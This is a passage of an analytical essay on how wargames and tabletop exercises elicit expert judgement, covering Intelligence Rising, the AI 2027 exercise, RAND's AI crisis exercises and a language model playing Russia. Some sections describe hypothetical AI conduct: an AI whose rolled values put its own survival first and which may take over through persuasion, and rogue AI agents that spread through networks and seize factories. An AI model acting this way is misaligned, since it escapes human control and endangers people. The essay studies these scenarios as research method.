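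After the debrief, the players privately give their probabilities again. If their average for the strait closing has risen from 30 per cent to 60, the game has changed their minds, but it may have made their estimates less accurate. Spending a day in a crisis where the strait closes could make closure seem more likely simply because it is easy to picture. To find out, the organisers could also question similar experts who only discuss the briefing, and score both groups once the outcomes are known. Most of the questions should be about things that will be settled within months, because it may never be possible to score the question about the closure.

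For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A player who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. Cooke faults this measure because someone who gives heads a 50 per cent chance on each of 100 tosses gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The organisers should therefore also count how often events happened when players gave them a 70 per cent chance.

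That count needs many separate events. Twenty players who answer the same ten questions produce 200 forecasts, but the organisers still have only ten events to learn from, because one surprise can make all twenty players wrong at once. They would do better to use the same players, or at least the same kinds of question, over several exercises.

The organisers must also state whether each question is about the real world or the game. If players predict whether the strait will close in the game, the organisers can score the predictions that afternoon. But the referee decides whether it closes, so a player can score well by knowing how the referee thinks.

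## Games about the race to advanced AI

A referee's beliefs matter even more in a game about a technology that nobody has built yet, because players can't cite a real case to show that a ruling is wrong. Two groups have run such games many times. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge started Intelligence Rising as an unstructured role-play in 2017. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop, runs an exercise linked to its written scenario, "AI 2027". Both games often produce a dangerous race between the United States and China. This may be because knowledgeable players expect such a race, or because the designers built it into the game.

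### How a turn works in Intelligence Rising

The players form four teams, two of them governments and two of them technology companies. The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list the United States, China, Alphabet (the parent company of Google) and Tencent. Most sessions have 8 to 12 players and, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, last four to five hours. Each turn covers two years and goes like this:

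1. Each team chooses two policy actions. These can be anything the players think of, such as proposing a treaty or blockading an island.
2. Each team divides its research capacity among the technologies on a chart. The chart has four levels, and the top one holds what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
3. All the teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep a policy action or their research secret.
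4. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, taking account of each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Dice settle some of the uncertain results. The facilitator then tells the players what has happened, and resolves secret moves in private.

The limit of two policy actions forces players to show their priorities. A government that uses both to try to win the next election has none left for a treaty. New AI products create "concerns", harmful side effects that lower a score for global stability unless somebody deals with them. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes every team loses.

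The rules still leave much to the facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they handled a company being nationalised and how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. The safety ruling can determine whether humanity survives in the game, so two groups could make the same decisions and get opposite endings.

### What recurred in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, six student groups and four groups from AI companies. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In 15 more, over half were training for such work.

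The companies usually raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments and cut corners on it near the end. No team ever delayed the release of radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Governments fell behind, and global stability typically dropped from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Players often stole AI models or research secrets. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team acted against Taiwan mainly to get computing power, and its army seized the island's chip factories.

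In the games that went better, cooperation between states usually helped, as did a pause before anyone reached the most advanced systems. This is consistent with the finding that nobody delayed a release, because these teams stopped before they had a finished system to release.

The study is now partly a historical record. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, players spent the first turns mostly on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. The designers also made the playable companies large firms, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this as a weakness, since small companies turned out to lead much of the real development.

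### Three facilitators as witnesses

These findings come from Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the games. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

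Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a file of their own forms. Each facilitator then answered three questions alone: what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and behaviour kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their views. The three then put their answers on virtual sticky notes and together sorted them into labelled clusters.

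The facilitators first wrote their answers alone, which was a good precaution, similar to the private first estimates in the IDEA protocol. But they had exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. They also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they warn that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. For the 26 games without forms, they relied mostly on memories up to nearly four years old, which carry the same risks as the nurses' recollections.

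This matters more for some claims than for others. The finding that no team delayed a release is probably right, because a delay would have been a striking exception that the facilitator would probably remember. The figure of a third for Taiwan is less certain, because the forms cover only 17 games and so cannot be used to check the count. Claims about why players acted as they did are weaker still, because the forms collected facilitators' accounts of events, not the players' own reasons.

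The study therefore mainly drew out what three facilitators had learned about their own game. Publishing the lists they wrote alone would make it stronger, because readers could see which lessons all three had noted before they talked. Counting each pattern separately in the 17 games with forms would also help.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believed that the game had changed many players' minds about AI, and promised a separate study using surveys and interviews. No results seem to have appeared by late 2026. Because that study would measure what the players learned from the game, it would not test elicitation, which depends on what the organisers learned from the players.

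### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The second game begins much closer to the crisis, in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best people. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. AI is speeding up AI research on both sides. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes this starting point as the last in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project thinks major governments are unlikely to intervene before then but will consider extreme moves afterwards.

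The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing it with about a dozen others. Two of them played the American president and his chief of staff, and one represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each round lasted half an hour and represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in "AI 2027".

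Adler began by rolling dice to determine what the AI valued. The roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human values, or one with a mixture of goals. The dice represent uncertainty, since Adler and the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want. They also prevent the player from choosing the AI's values to suit their own preferences.

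However, someone has to decide what each roll of the die means. If eight of the ten numbers produced a dangerous AI, most games would include one no matter how wisely the humans played. A report on a set of games should therefore give these odds as well as how the games ended, and compare games in which the AI had similar goals.

A facilitator from the project decides whether the players' plans work. This is especially hard for the AI's plans. Adler admitted that a real superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could probably devise better plans than any of those he made for the AI. A facilitator can make up for this by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but then the AI's strength in the game depends on the facilitator's opinion. One player's game convinced them that an AI could take over the world early through persuasion, but they were unsure whether real AIs would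 be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

The project has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every run, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few.

### From the exercises to "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It has one disastrous ending and one better one. According to its summary, the scenario draws on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback.

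The project's website cites "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of people. *AI 2027*, a teaching guide to the scenario, puts the number of exercises at roughly 25. The larger figure fits "hundreds of people" better, because 25 games of 8 to 14 players would have 200 to 350 places, while a dozen would have at most 168.

AI Futures Project says the exercises helped its thinking, but does not trace any event in the story to a particular run. The exercises most plausibly contributed to the part after April 2027, where the plot depends on what governments and companies decide. Players can show how a president might respond to a stolen model, or suggest a move the writers had missed. Players are much less useful for forecasting next year's test scores, which the writers could extrapolate from past results.

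This division matters because the published checks cover 2025. An early one, *Checking in on AI-2027*, estimated in autumn 2025 that progress was about a month behind the scenario's predictions for the middle of the year. The forecast was then only a few months old, so even a month's delay meant noticeably slower progress than predicted. For example, an event forecast for four months ahead that takes five has happened at 80 per cent of the predicted speed.

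The scenario's own writers were stricter, finding in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that progress on measurable quantities, averaged by category, had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, but the writers preferred to average by category because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, for example that coding agents would work more independently while personal assistants struggled to find users.

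| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it in October |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was about 0 to 2 months |

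Neither this accuracy nor the errors on test scores reflect on the exercises, at least in the form the project describes, because play starts in April 2027. Only the lead over rivals bears directly on the exercise, because the exercise assumes that one American company is ahead. If several companies are equally advanced, a president who wants to slow AI down has to reach an agreement with all of them, and a spy has more places to steal from. The designers could easily add a version with three equally advanced companies.

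A forecasting survey run by the website AI Digest offers a rough comparison with people who only answered questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. The respondents also expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 per cent by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas "AI 2027" came close on OpenAI's. The questions and deadlines differed, so the comparison cannot show which method was better. But both forecasts overestimated test scores, which suggests that a year or more of running exercises did not keep this mistake out of "AI 2027".

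A proper test would use the decisions the exercise is about. Before and after play, players could estimate the probability that the American government will take control of an AI company by a certain date, or that one government will publicly accuse another of stealing a leading model. The writers could have done the same before their first run and after their twenty-fifth. That would have shown which of their views the games had changed, and eventually whether the new estimates were more accurate.

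Runs held since April 2025 cannot confirm the forecast in "AI 2027", because their starting point and the speed of AI progress both come from it. If a game reaches superintelligence on schedule, that mostly reflects the timetable the organisers set.

### What players report

Adler says in his title that the exercise changed how he thinks about AI risk, and he valued seeing the crisis from the AI's side. Other players describe smaller, more specific gains. In one AI Futures game, missiles destroyed much of the world's stock of computing power, and one player noticed that Taiwan had become more important. If Taiwan's factories were adding 3 per cent to the world's stock each month and an attack destroyed two thirds of that stock, the same output would then add 9 per cent. Anyone can check this reasoning without trusting the game, which makes it more useful than the game's ending.

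The main complaint is about the game master's rulings. One participant wished the simulation would respond accurately to players' creative strategies, and felt limited because the game master had time only for quick, improvised decisions. The same participant thought they had learned about as much from a different game that lasted an hour and a half.

Notes that players wrote from memory within days of one online game of Intelligence Rising show how misleading a game's ending can be. All four teams had agreed to stop most research into more capable AI. Alphabet openly broke the agreement, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. A summary of these events would suggest that the players thought such agreements were fragile and expected China to use force.

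But Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret and had not understood how secret moves worked. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator said that other countries would condone military action. The attack therefore happened in large part because of a misunderstood rule and a hint from the facilitator. Facilitators could catch many of these problems by recording every suggestion they make and asking players after each turn whether they could do what they intended.

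The American player in that game was shaken by how readily they had gambled with the fate of the world. They also pointed out that the rules allowed one team to win or everyone to lose, but not all the teams to win together, and asked for a version that did. The request is sensible, and it bears on whether the players' recklessness came from them or from the rules.

### Players' knowledge or designers' assumptions

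Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies usually outpaced governments in 43 games of Intelligence Rising. They say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Because all 43 games shared this assumption, the repeated result may reflect the design, and repetition strengthens the finding less than it normally would. The games do show that players in government roles rarely acted early enough by the standard the designers had set.

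The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would see it might be faster than they had assumed. Real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than the designers had anticipated. This was lucky, and they had chosen the pace for teaching, so the result is no evidence about the players' judgement. Teaching was the game's main purpose. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre where much of the work took place, says the game lets decision-makers test their assumptions, which means they are supposed to leave with different beliefs from those they brought.

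Gruetzemacher and colleagues helpfully list the relevant part of the game next to each recurring pattern. The next step would be to change that part and see whether the pattern still appears.

| What keeps happening | What in the design may cause it | A change that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | AI advances quickly, and each government gets two policy actions every two years | Halve the speed of progress, or give governments four actions |
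| Nobody delays a release for safety | Teams have their own victory conditions | Let some groups win only together |
| Teams steal models and secrets | Every team has a cyber power score, which suggests using it | Remove the score and see who still proposes theft |
| A new American president breaks agreements | Dice can change the party in power every second turn | Give the new president's role to somebody from that party |
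| The United States and China escalate in the AI Futures exercise | China has already stolen the model when play begins | Start some games before any theft |

The fourth row shows how hard the patterns are to interpret. Games often became unstable when power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that the same thing was happening in reality. He may have been right about events, but he and his colleagues also observed that even American players were poor at switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Some of the disruption in the games may have come from people who would never vote Republican playing a caricature of a Republican president.

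Players usually made the Chinese government at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. Most were from Europe or the United States and felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, so this is weak evidence about how the Chinese government would act. Organisers who want better evidence could recruit specialists on Chinese policy, much as RAND has brought officials into its exercises on AI crises.

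A few organisers have tried informal variations. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the AI Futures exercise for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement, who met in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisers wrote a new scenario set in 2029, about Chinese technology for intensive chicken farming. The game still ended with the United States and China close to world war, as the organisers' earlier runs had. One player found it "striking" that both versions of the animal welfare game ended this way.

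The new players and subject make the pattern look more robust. However, the organisers kept the basic form of the exercise, had help from members of the AI Futures Project, and announced partway through the game that American companies had built artificial general intelligence. They also said that next time they would make players focus more on animals and less on the AI race. The similar endings may therefore show only that the parts they kept lead to war.

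The AI Futures Project has varied its game's assumptions about the American and Chinese governments. In one version, the American government is competent, very worried about AI, and leads an international agreement to pause. In another, the Chinese government is competent and very worried, and the American government behaves as the organisers expect. Someone who played both reported that the humans won easily in the first and the AIs won easily in the second. The player thought this was because China had less computing power and influence, and so had little to offer an unwilling American government. This is a useful argument about bargaining power, but it is based on one game of each version, and the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought China could have played more boldly.

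Reliable comparisons need more games. Suppose organisers ran ten games in which each team had its own victory conditions and ten in which the teams could win only together. If no group in the first set delayed a release and three in the second did, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. If five in the second set delayed, chance would produce such a difference only about 3 per cent of the time, and the organisers could reasonably conclude that the victory conditions had caused much of the recklessness.

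Comparing different players would take less work, because some of the games have already taken place. Green's students often predicted real decisions from a good briefing, so a pattern that appears equally with students and AI company staff probably comes from the briefing or the rules. Student groups played six games of Intelligence Rising, and AI company staff played four. If enough of these are among the 17 games with forms, the facilitators could look for moves that only the company staff made, since those would be the most likely to reflect knowledge the designers lacked.

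It is also easier to see what players know when they challenge the game's design. The Intelligence Rising team added a way to model computing power in more detail after one participant asked for it. Many players objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection under the heading of misconceptions, but allow that it may be a realistic view of how markets work. The facilitator could have asked each of these players what would stop such a company, and written down the answers before ruling on whether the company succeeded.

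## RAND's exercises with officials on AI crises

In the AI Futures exercise, one player acts as the American president. RAND's exercises on AI crises simulate an earlier step, the meeting where senior advisers work out what to recommend to the president. Some of RAND's players have attended such meetings, so they may know things about how governments behave that the designers did not put into the briefing.

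### From nuclear weapons to cyberattacks

RAND calls the format "the Day After" and used it in the early 1990s to study how the United States should respond if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. As Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) explain in *"The Day After..." Study*, teams of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote a memo at each of three steps. They began with a crisis, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons, then moved to the day after somebody had used one. Finally, they went back months or years, to "the day before", and discussed which policies could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. Across four scenarios, 239 people took part at least once.

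The team had considered other methods. A literature review would have covered only the few people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. In a two-sided game, with another team playing the new nuclear power, each run might have gone differently, making the groups hard to compare. Green's later experiments suggest that leaving out the opponent makes forecasts less accurate. But Millot and colleagues mainly wanted to find the schools of thought that would dominate debate in Washington, and claimed no statistical relevance for their results.

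In 1995 RAND applied the format to cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of a crisis between Iran and the United States. The players concluded that the United States might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it. The organisers also proposed a "minimum essential information infrastructure" that would keep the country working during an attack. The players found the idea very attractive, though some were unsure how to achieve it, and the report recommended a feasibility study. This is a reasonable way to get experts' opinions of an idea that someone else came up with.

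### Two hours and two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which RAND calls Infinite Potential. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In the reported runs, the facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the others played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

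In each turn, an expert briefs the players on events and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, possible actions and their consequences, and a note-taker records it. The possible actions include options prepared by the players' imaginary staff. After the second turn, the facilitator asks the players to look back at what they recommended in the first. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis, as in the nuclear exercises.

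RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' decisions do not seem to affect what happens next. By NATO's definition, that makes the format a tabletop exercise, not a wargame. The fixed script also makes groups easier to compare, because they all face the same bad news, but the exercise can't show whether any group's response would have worked.

### Who attacked Los Angeles?

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The groups were very different.

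| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations.

The first turn opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

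In all four runs, the players' response depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The players therefore wanted a faster way to identify attackers and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

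The designers did not tell the players who was responsible and made that one of the questions for the first turn, so it is unsurprising that the players discussed it. The more useful finding is that they cared because the best response to one attacker would rule out the best response to another.

The organisers could learn more by having each player privately write down, before the second turn, how likely it is that China is responsible and how likely it would have to be before they would mobilise. One player might act at 40 per cent and another only at 90, a difference that group discussion can hide. The written answers would also guard against hindsight bias when players review their decisions at the end.

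All four groups wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable systems, whereas in 1995 there was broad agreement that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence. Opinion may have changed, or robots that kill people may call for a different response. But RAND's outline of the first turn already has the government considering a shutdown, so the idea probably came at least partly from the organisers. The obstacles came from the players, who pointed out that the government is poorly equipped to order a shutdown, that it would need the manufacturers' help, and that many of the robots may come from abroad.

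### From notes to needs

Note-takers listened for "key issues", "capabilities" and "playbooks". Key issues were the uncertain judgements on which the players' decisions depended. Capabilities were things the players wished the government had, and playbooks were plans they wished somebody had already written. RAND analysts who had watched the exercises then reviewed the notes and compared the runs. Their analysis included needs that the players had only implied.

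| What the players said | What the analysts inferred that the government needs |
|---|---|
| They did not know which systems to shut down | Knowledge of which systems are in use, and possibly shutdown switches and manual backups |
| They had to understand the rogue AI before they could respond well | A way to study AI models quickly |
| It would help to capture copies of the AI | The cyber skills to capture them quickly |
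| Emergency measures might do serious economic and social harm | Research on the side effects of such measures |

This is a good way to look for tacit knowledge, but the same remark can support several inferences. A group that can't decide what to shut down may lack a list of systems or the legal authority to shut them down. Smith and colleagues often use words such as "implied", which helps readers tell the players' statements from the analysts' inferences. They do not report whether a second analyst would have drawn the same conclusions. Militello's coders agreed only moderately on what nurses had done, and inferring an unstated need is probably harder. RAND could have a second analyst list needs from the same notes, then send both lists to the players and ask which needs they recognise.

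The notes are a weak point. A note-taker listening for issues, capabilities and playbooks may leave out a remark that fits none of them, and nobody can recover it later without a full transcript like the one BDM made in 1980. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, counts "moments of hesitation" among the data the games produce, but notes of this kind are unlikely to capture many of them. A recording would, although some serving officials might speak less freely if they knew they were being recorded.

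The players could also ask for things without giving anything up. The four runs produced a list of seven main capabilities and five playbooks, and a government could easily agree that it wants all twelve. If the facilitator told the players there was money for only two, they would have to show their priorities.

Smith and colleagues note when a point came up in only one or two runs, but not which ones. In one run, for example, players realised that the AI agents would probably have compromised the world's telephone and data networks, so any plan that relied on calling companies and allies might fail. It would be more informative to know whether this came from the group of eleven officials or the group with nine junior analysts. Points that all four groups made cannot depend much on experience in government, because the third group had almost none. As with Green's students, the briefing may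 have been enough for players to come up with these points.

### Germany, the Netherlands and France

The European exercises included more officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

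The scenario was about FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had given its developer public money and political support. In the second turn, an equally capable competitor with few safeguards appeared. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. A government can put pressure on a company it funds, but that does little about copies of a model that criminals already have.

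The most important finding was how much the governments depended on the developer. They had no reliable way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they had to use the developer's voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments. The officials wanted their own technical experts and regular information from developers. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get this information.

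The scenario probably created some of this dependence, since the organisers decided what information the players received. But the officials were well placed to know whether their own governments had another source. The organisers could check this by asking each official, before play, which agency they would call to test a dangerous model, then asking that agency whether it could do so within a week. This check would be especially worthwhile because one of the organisers tests models for a living and has some interest in the conclusion that governments need more testing.

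The officials also had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Observing this delay is better evidence that thresholds would be useful than hearing officials say so. Real ministers might still lose less time, because their staff would have classified the attacks before the meeting.

The officials also struggled with the politics. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company and damaging a business it considered a strategic asset. Someone who has worked with ministers may have a good sense of how long they would put off such an admission, which is hard to learn from documents.

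### What officials know and what they cannot know

Officials' remarks about institutions deserve more weight than their remarks about AI. They have seen how slowly agencies share information and which decisions ministers avoid, but none of them has dealt with an AI like the one in the Robot Insurgency. The players recognised this and asked for a psychological analysis of the rogue AI's intentions. Their ideas for fighting it ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, but the exercise could not show which would work.

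The same problem affects the exercises on biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, held with 119 people, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. A key issue was whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely. The exercises can show that officials' decisions depend on the answer, but biologists have to provide it.

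RAND does not score the players' accuracy. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", but advice on how to prepare still depends on predictions. Anyone who recommends paying for faster attribution, for example, is assuming that attribution would otherwise be too slow. Claims about institutions are fairly easy to test. If players say the government could not shut down a city's delivery robots, an agency could hold a drill and time how long it takes to reach every operator. The players could estimate the time beforehand, and a series of such drills would show how accurate and well calibrated each player's estimates were.

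### More games, but how much more evidence?

By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Some findings recur across the exercises. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players had to judge whether an American company had really built artificial general intelligence, as it claimed when it asked for government support. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, based on 26 games, also recommends that governments evaluate advanced AI themselves rather than rely on what companies report.

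Uncertainty about who was responsible also came up again. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six RAND sessions in 2025 in which players never established whether China was behind a wave of cyberattacks, but many argued for aggressive countermeasures anyway. In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to identify the source of a Chinese influence campaign in time to respond.

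These repetitions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same organisation designed the scenarios and built the uncertainty into them. Some games may also appear in more than one report. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, some of which use a scenario called Business and Civil Society that also appears in the economic report. It also includes a European energy scenario, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios over some of the same months. Adding up the totals could therefore overstate how many groups reached a given conclusion.

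RAND has also begun to combine the exercises with other methods. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses five exercises, interviews and a literature review to study how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of AI. It presents its main finding as the result of all three methods. Listing what came only from the exercises would help show whether two hours of role-play adds anything to an interview.

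Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its suggested actions between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible while a design is new, but it makes the runs harder to compare. They do not say what they changed, so a difference between the first group and the fourth could come from the players or the scenario.

The RAND researchers plan to make larger changes deliberately, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. This could test their main finding if they randomly assigned similar groups to play with or without that ability. If both sets still chose mostly to protect critical infrastructure and isolate data centres, knowing who was responsible would matter less than the 2025 players believed.

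## Language models as players and judges

RAND's planned comparisons need many similar groups of officials, who are hard to bring together. A language model can play the same scenario hundreds of times. Organisers have tried using models to stand in for experts, play the opposing side, rule on moves, and transcribe or categorise what people said. If a model replaces the experts, the organisers can learn nothing new from them, but the experts still play when models do the other jobs.

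### An AI plays Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a crisis game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) explains in *Playing the Adversary* that the game was meant to test the AI as an opponent, not to train or assess the participants.

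The institute used an off-the-shelf model, "ChatGPT 4.0", which was already old by then. Most of the preparation went into the prompt, the written instructions for the model. The prompt gave each Russian institution a weight, with the largest for Putin's regime. It also set a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The weights could shift slightly during play, for example by 0.1 towards the defence ministry if NATO used force. Each turn, the model had to produce one national decision, a rationale of two or three sentences, and a line on each institution's view.

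The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard, under naval escort, in waters where Norway controls the resources. Both sides made opening moves at the same time, and four more turns followed. In each turn, every country submitted its own priorities. The attachés then had thirty minutes to agree on a NATO response by majority. If they failed, countries could still act alone. A game master checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

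When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. In response, some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument.

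This disagreement is the most useful result for elicitation because it shows where the allies' priorities diverge. The AI only had to be plausible enough to provoke it, and did not have to predict what Russia would really do. Wolfe does not say which countries took which side, but the priorities each country submitted before the discussion would help show this, much like the private first estimates in the IDEA protocol.

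### What the experts corrected

Afterwards the attachés and four Russia specialists who had not played assessed the AI's behaviour. They recognised its mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations as typically Russian, but they also found many faults.

| What the AI did | Correction | How to check the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" | The convention provides for no such zones | Read the convention |
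| Offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas | Russia does not export it to Poland | Look at trade records |
| Raised the pressure in small, steady steps | Russia swings between restraint and sharp, disproportionate action | Compare its conduct in past crises |
| Made no direct nuclear threats | Russia often tests its opponents' nerve, expecting them to back down | Have specialists forecast its moves in future crises |
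| Ran every operation smoothly | Corruption, bottlenecks and misleading internal reports hamper real operations | Study past operations |

The Latvian attaché usefully noticed the mistake about the convention during play, but anyone could have looked it up. The corrections about Russian risk-taking are closer to what organisers hope to draw out. The specialists said, for example, that avoiding humiliation often matters more to Russian leaders than material costs and benefits, which nobody had put in the prompt. This may be one of Collins's mismatched saliences, something the specialists found too obvious to mention until they saw the AI ignore it. However, these claims about Russia are also familiar, so the AI's mistakes may only have prompted the specialists to repeat published opinion.

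The corrections reflect the prompt as much as the model, because the prompt penalised escalation and left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Wolfe acknowledges both problems and recommends giving the AI a profile of the leader's temperament, a clear objective, and instructions to record the options it rejects. Specialists would have to supply most of that profile, so preparing the next game might draw out more of their knowledge than playing it.

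Wolfe concludes that an AI can keep up coherent pressure over several turns but tends to play a state as too rational, and that its accuracy is inherently hard to validate. The specialists who reviewed the moves presumably knew that a machine had played Russia, which may have led them to look for machine-like behaviour. The organisers could make the reviews more informative by mixing in moves written by a human specialist and hiding who wrote which. They could also ask each reviewer to write down what Russia would have done instead. If four reviewers gave four different answers, their shared complaint that the AI was too rational would reflect less agreement about how Russia behaves than it seems to.

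### Models in the experts' seats

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) is an early paper on games with free-text moves. It presents Snow Globe, software that lets models act as players, referee and analyst. Snow Globe took under a minute to run a tabletop exercise that might take a small group of people twenty. Hogan and Brennen also simulated a dispute between two invented countries, with 20 runs for each pair of leaders. War broke out once when both leaders had instructions to avoid it at all costs, four times when one did, and 14 times when neither did. This is unsurprising, because leaders without those instructions were told to pursue their goals even if that meant war.

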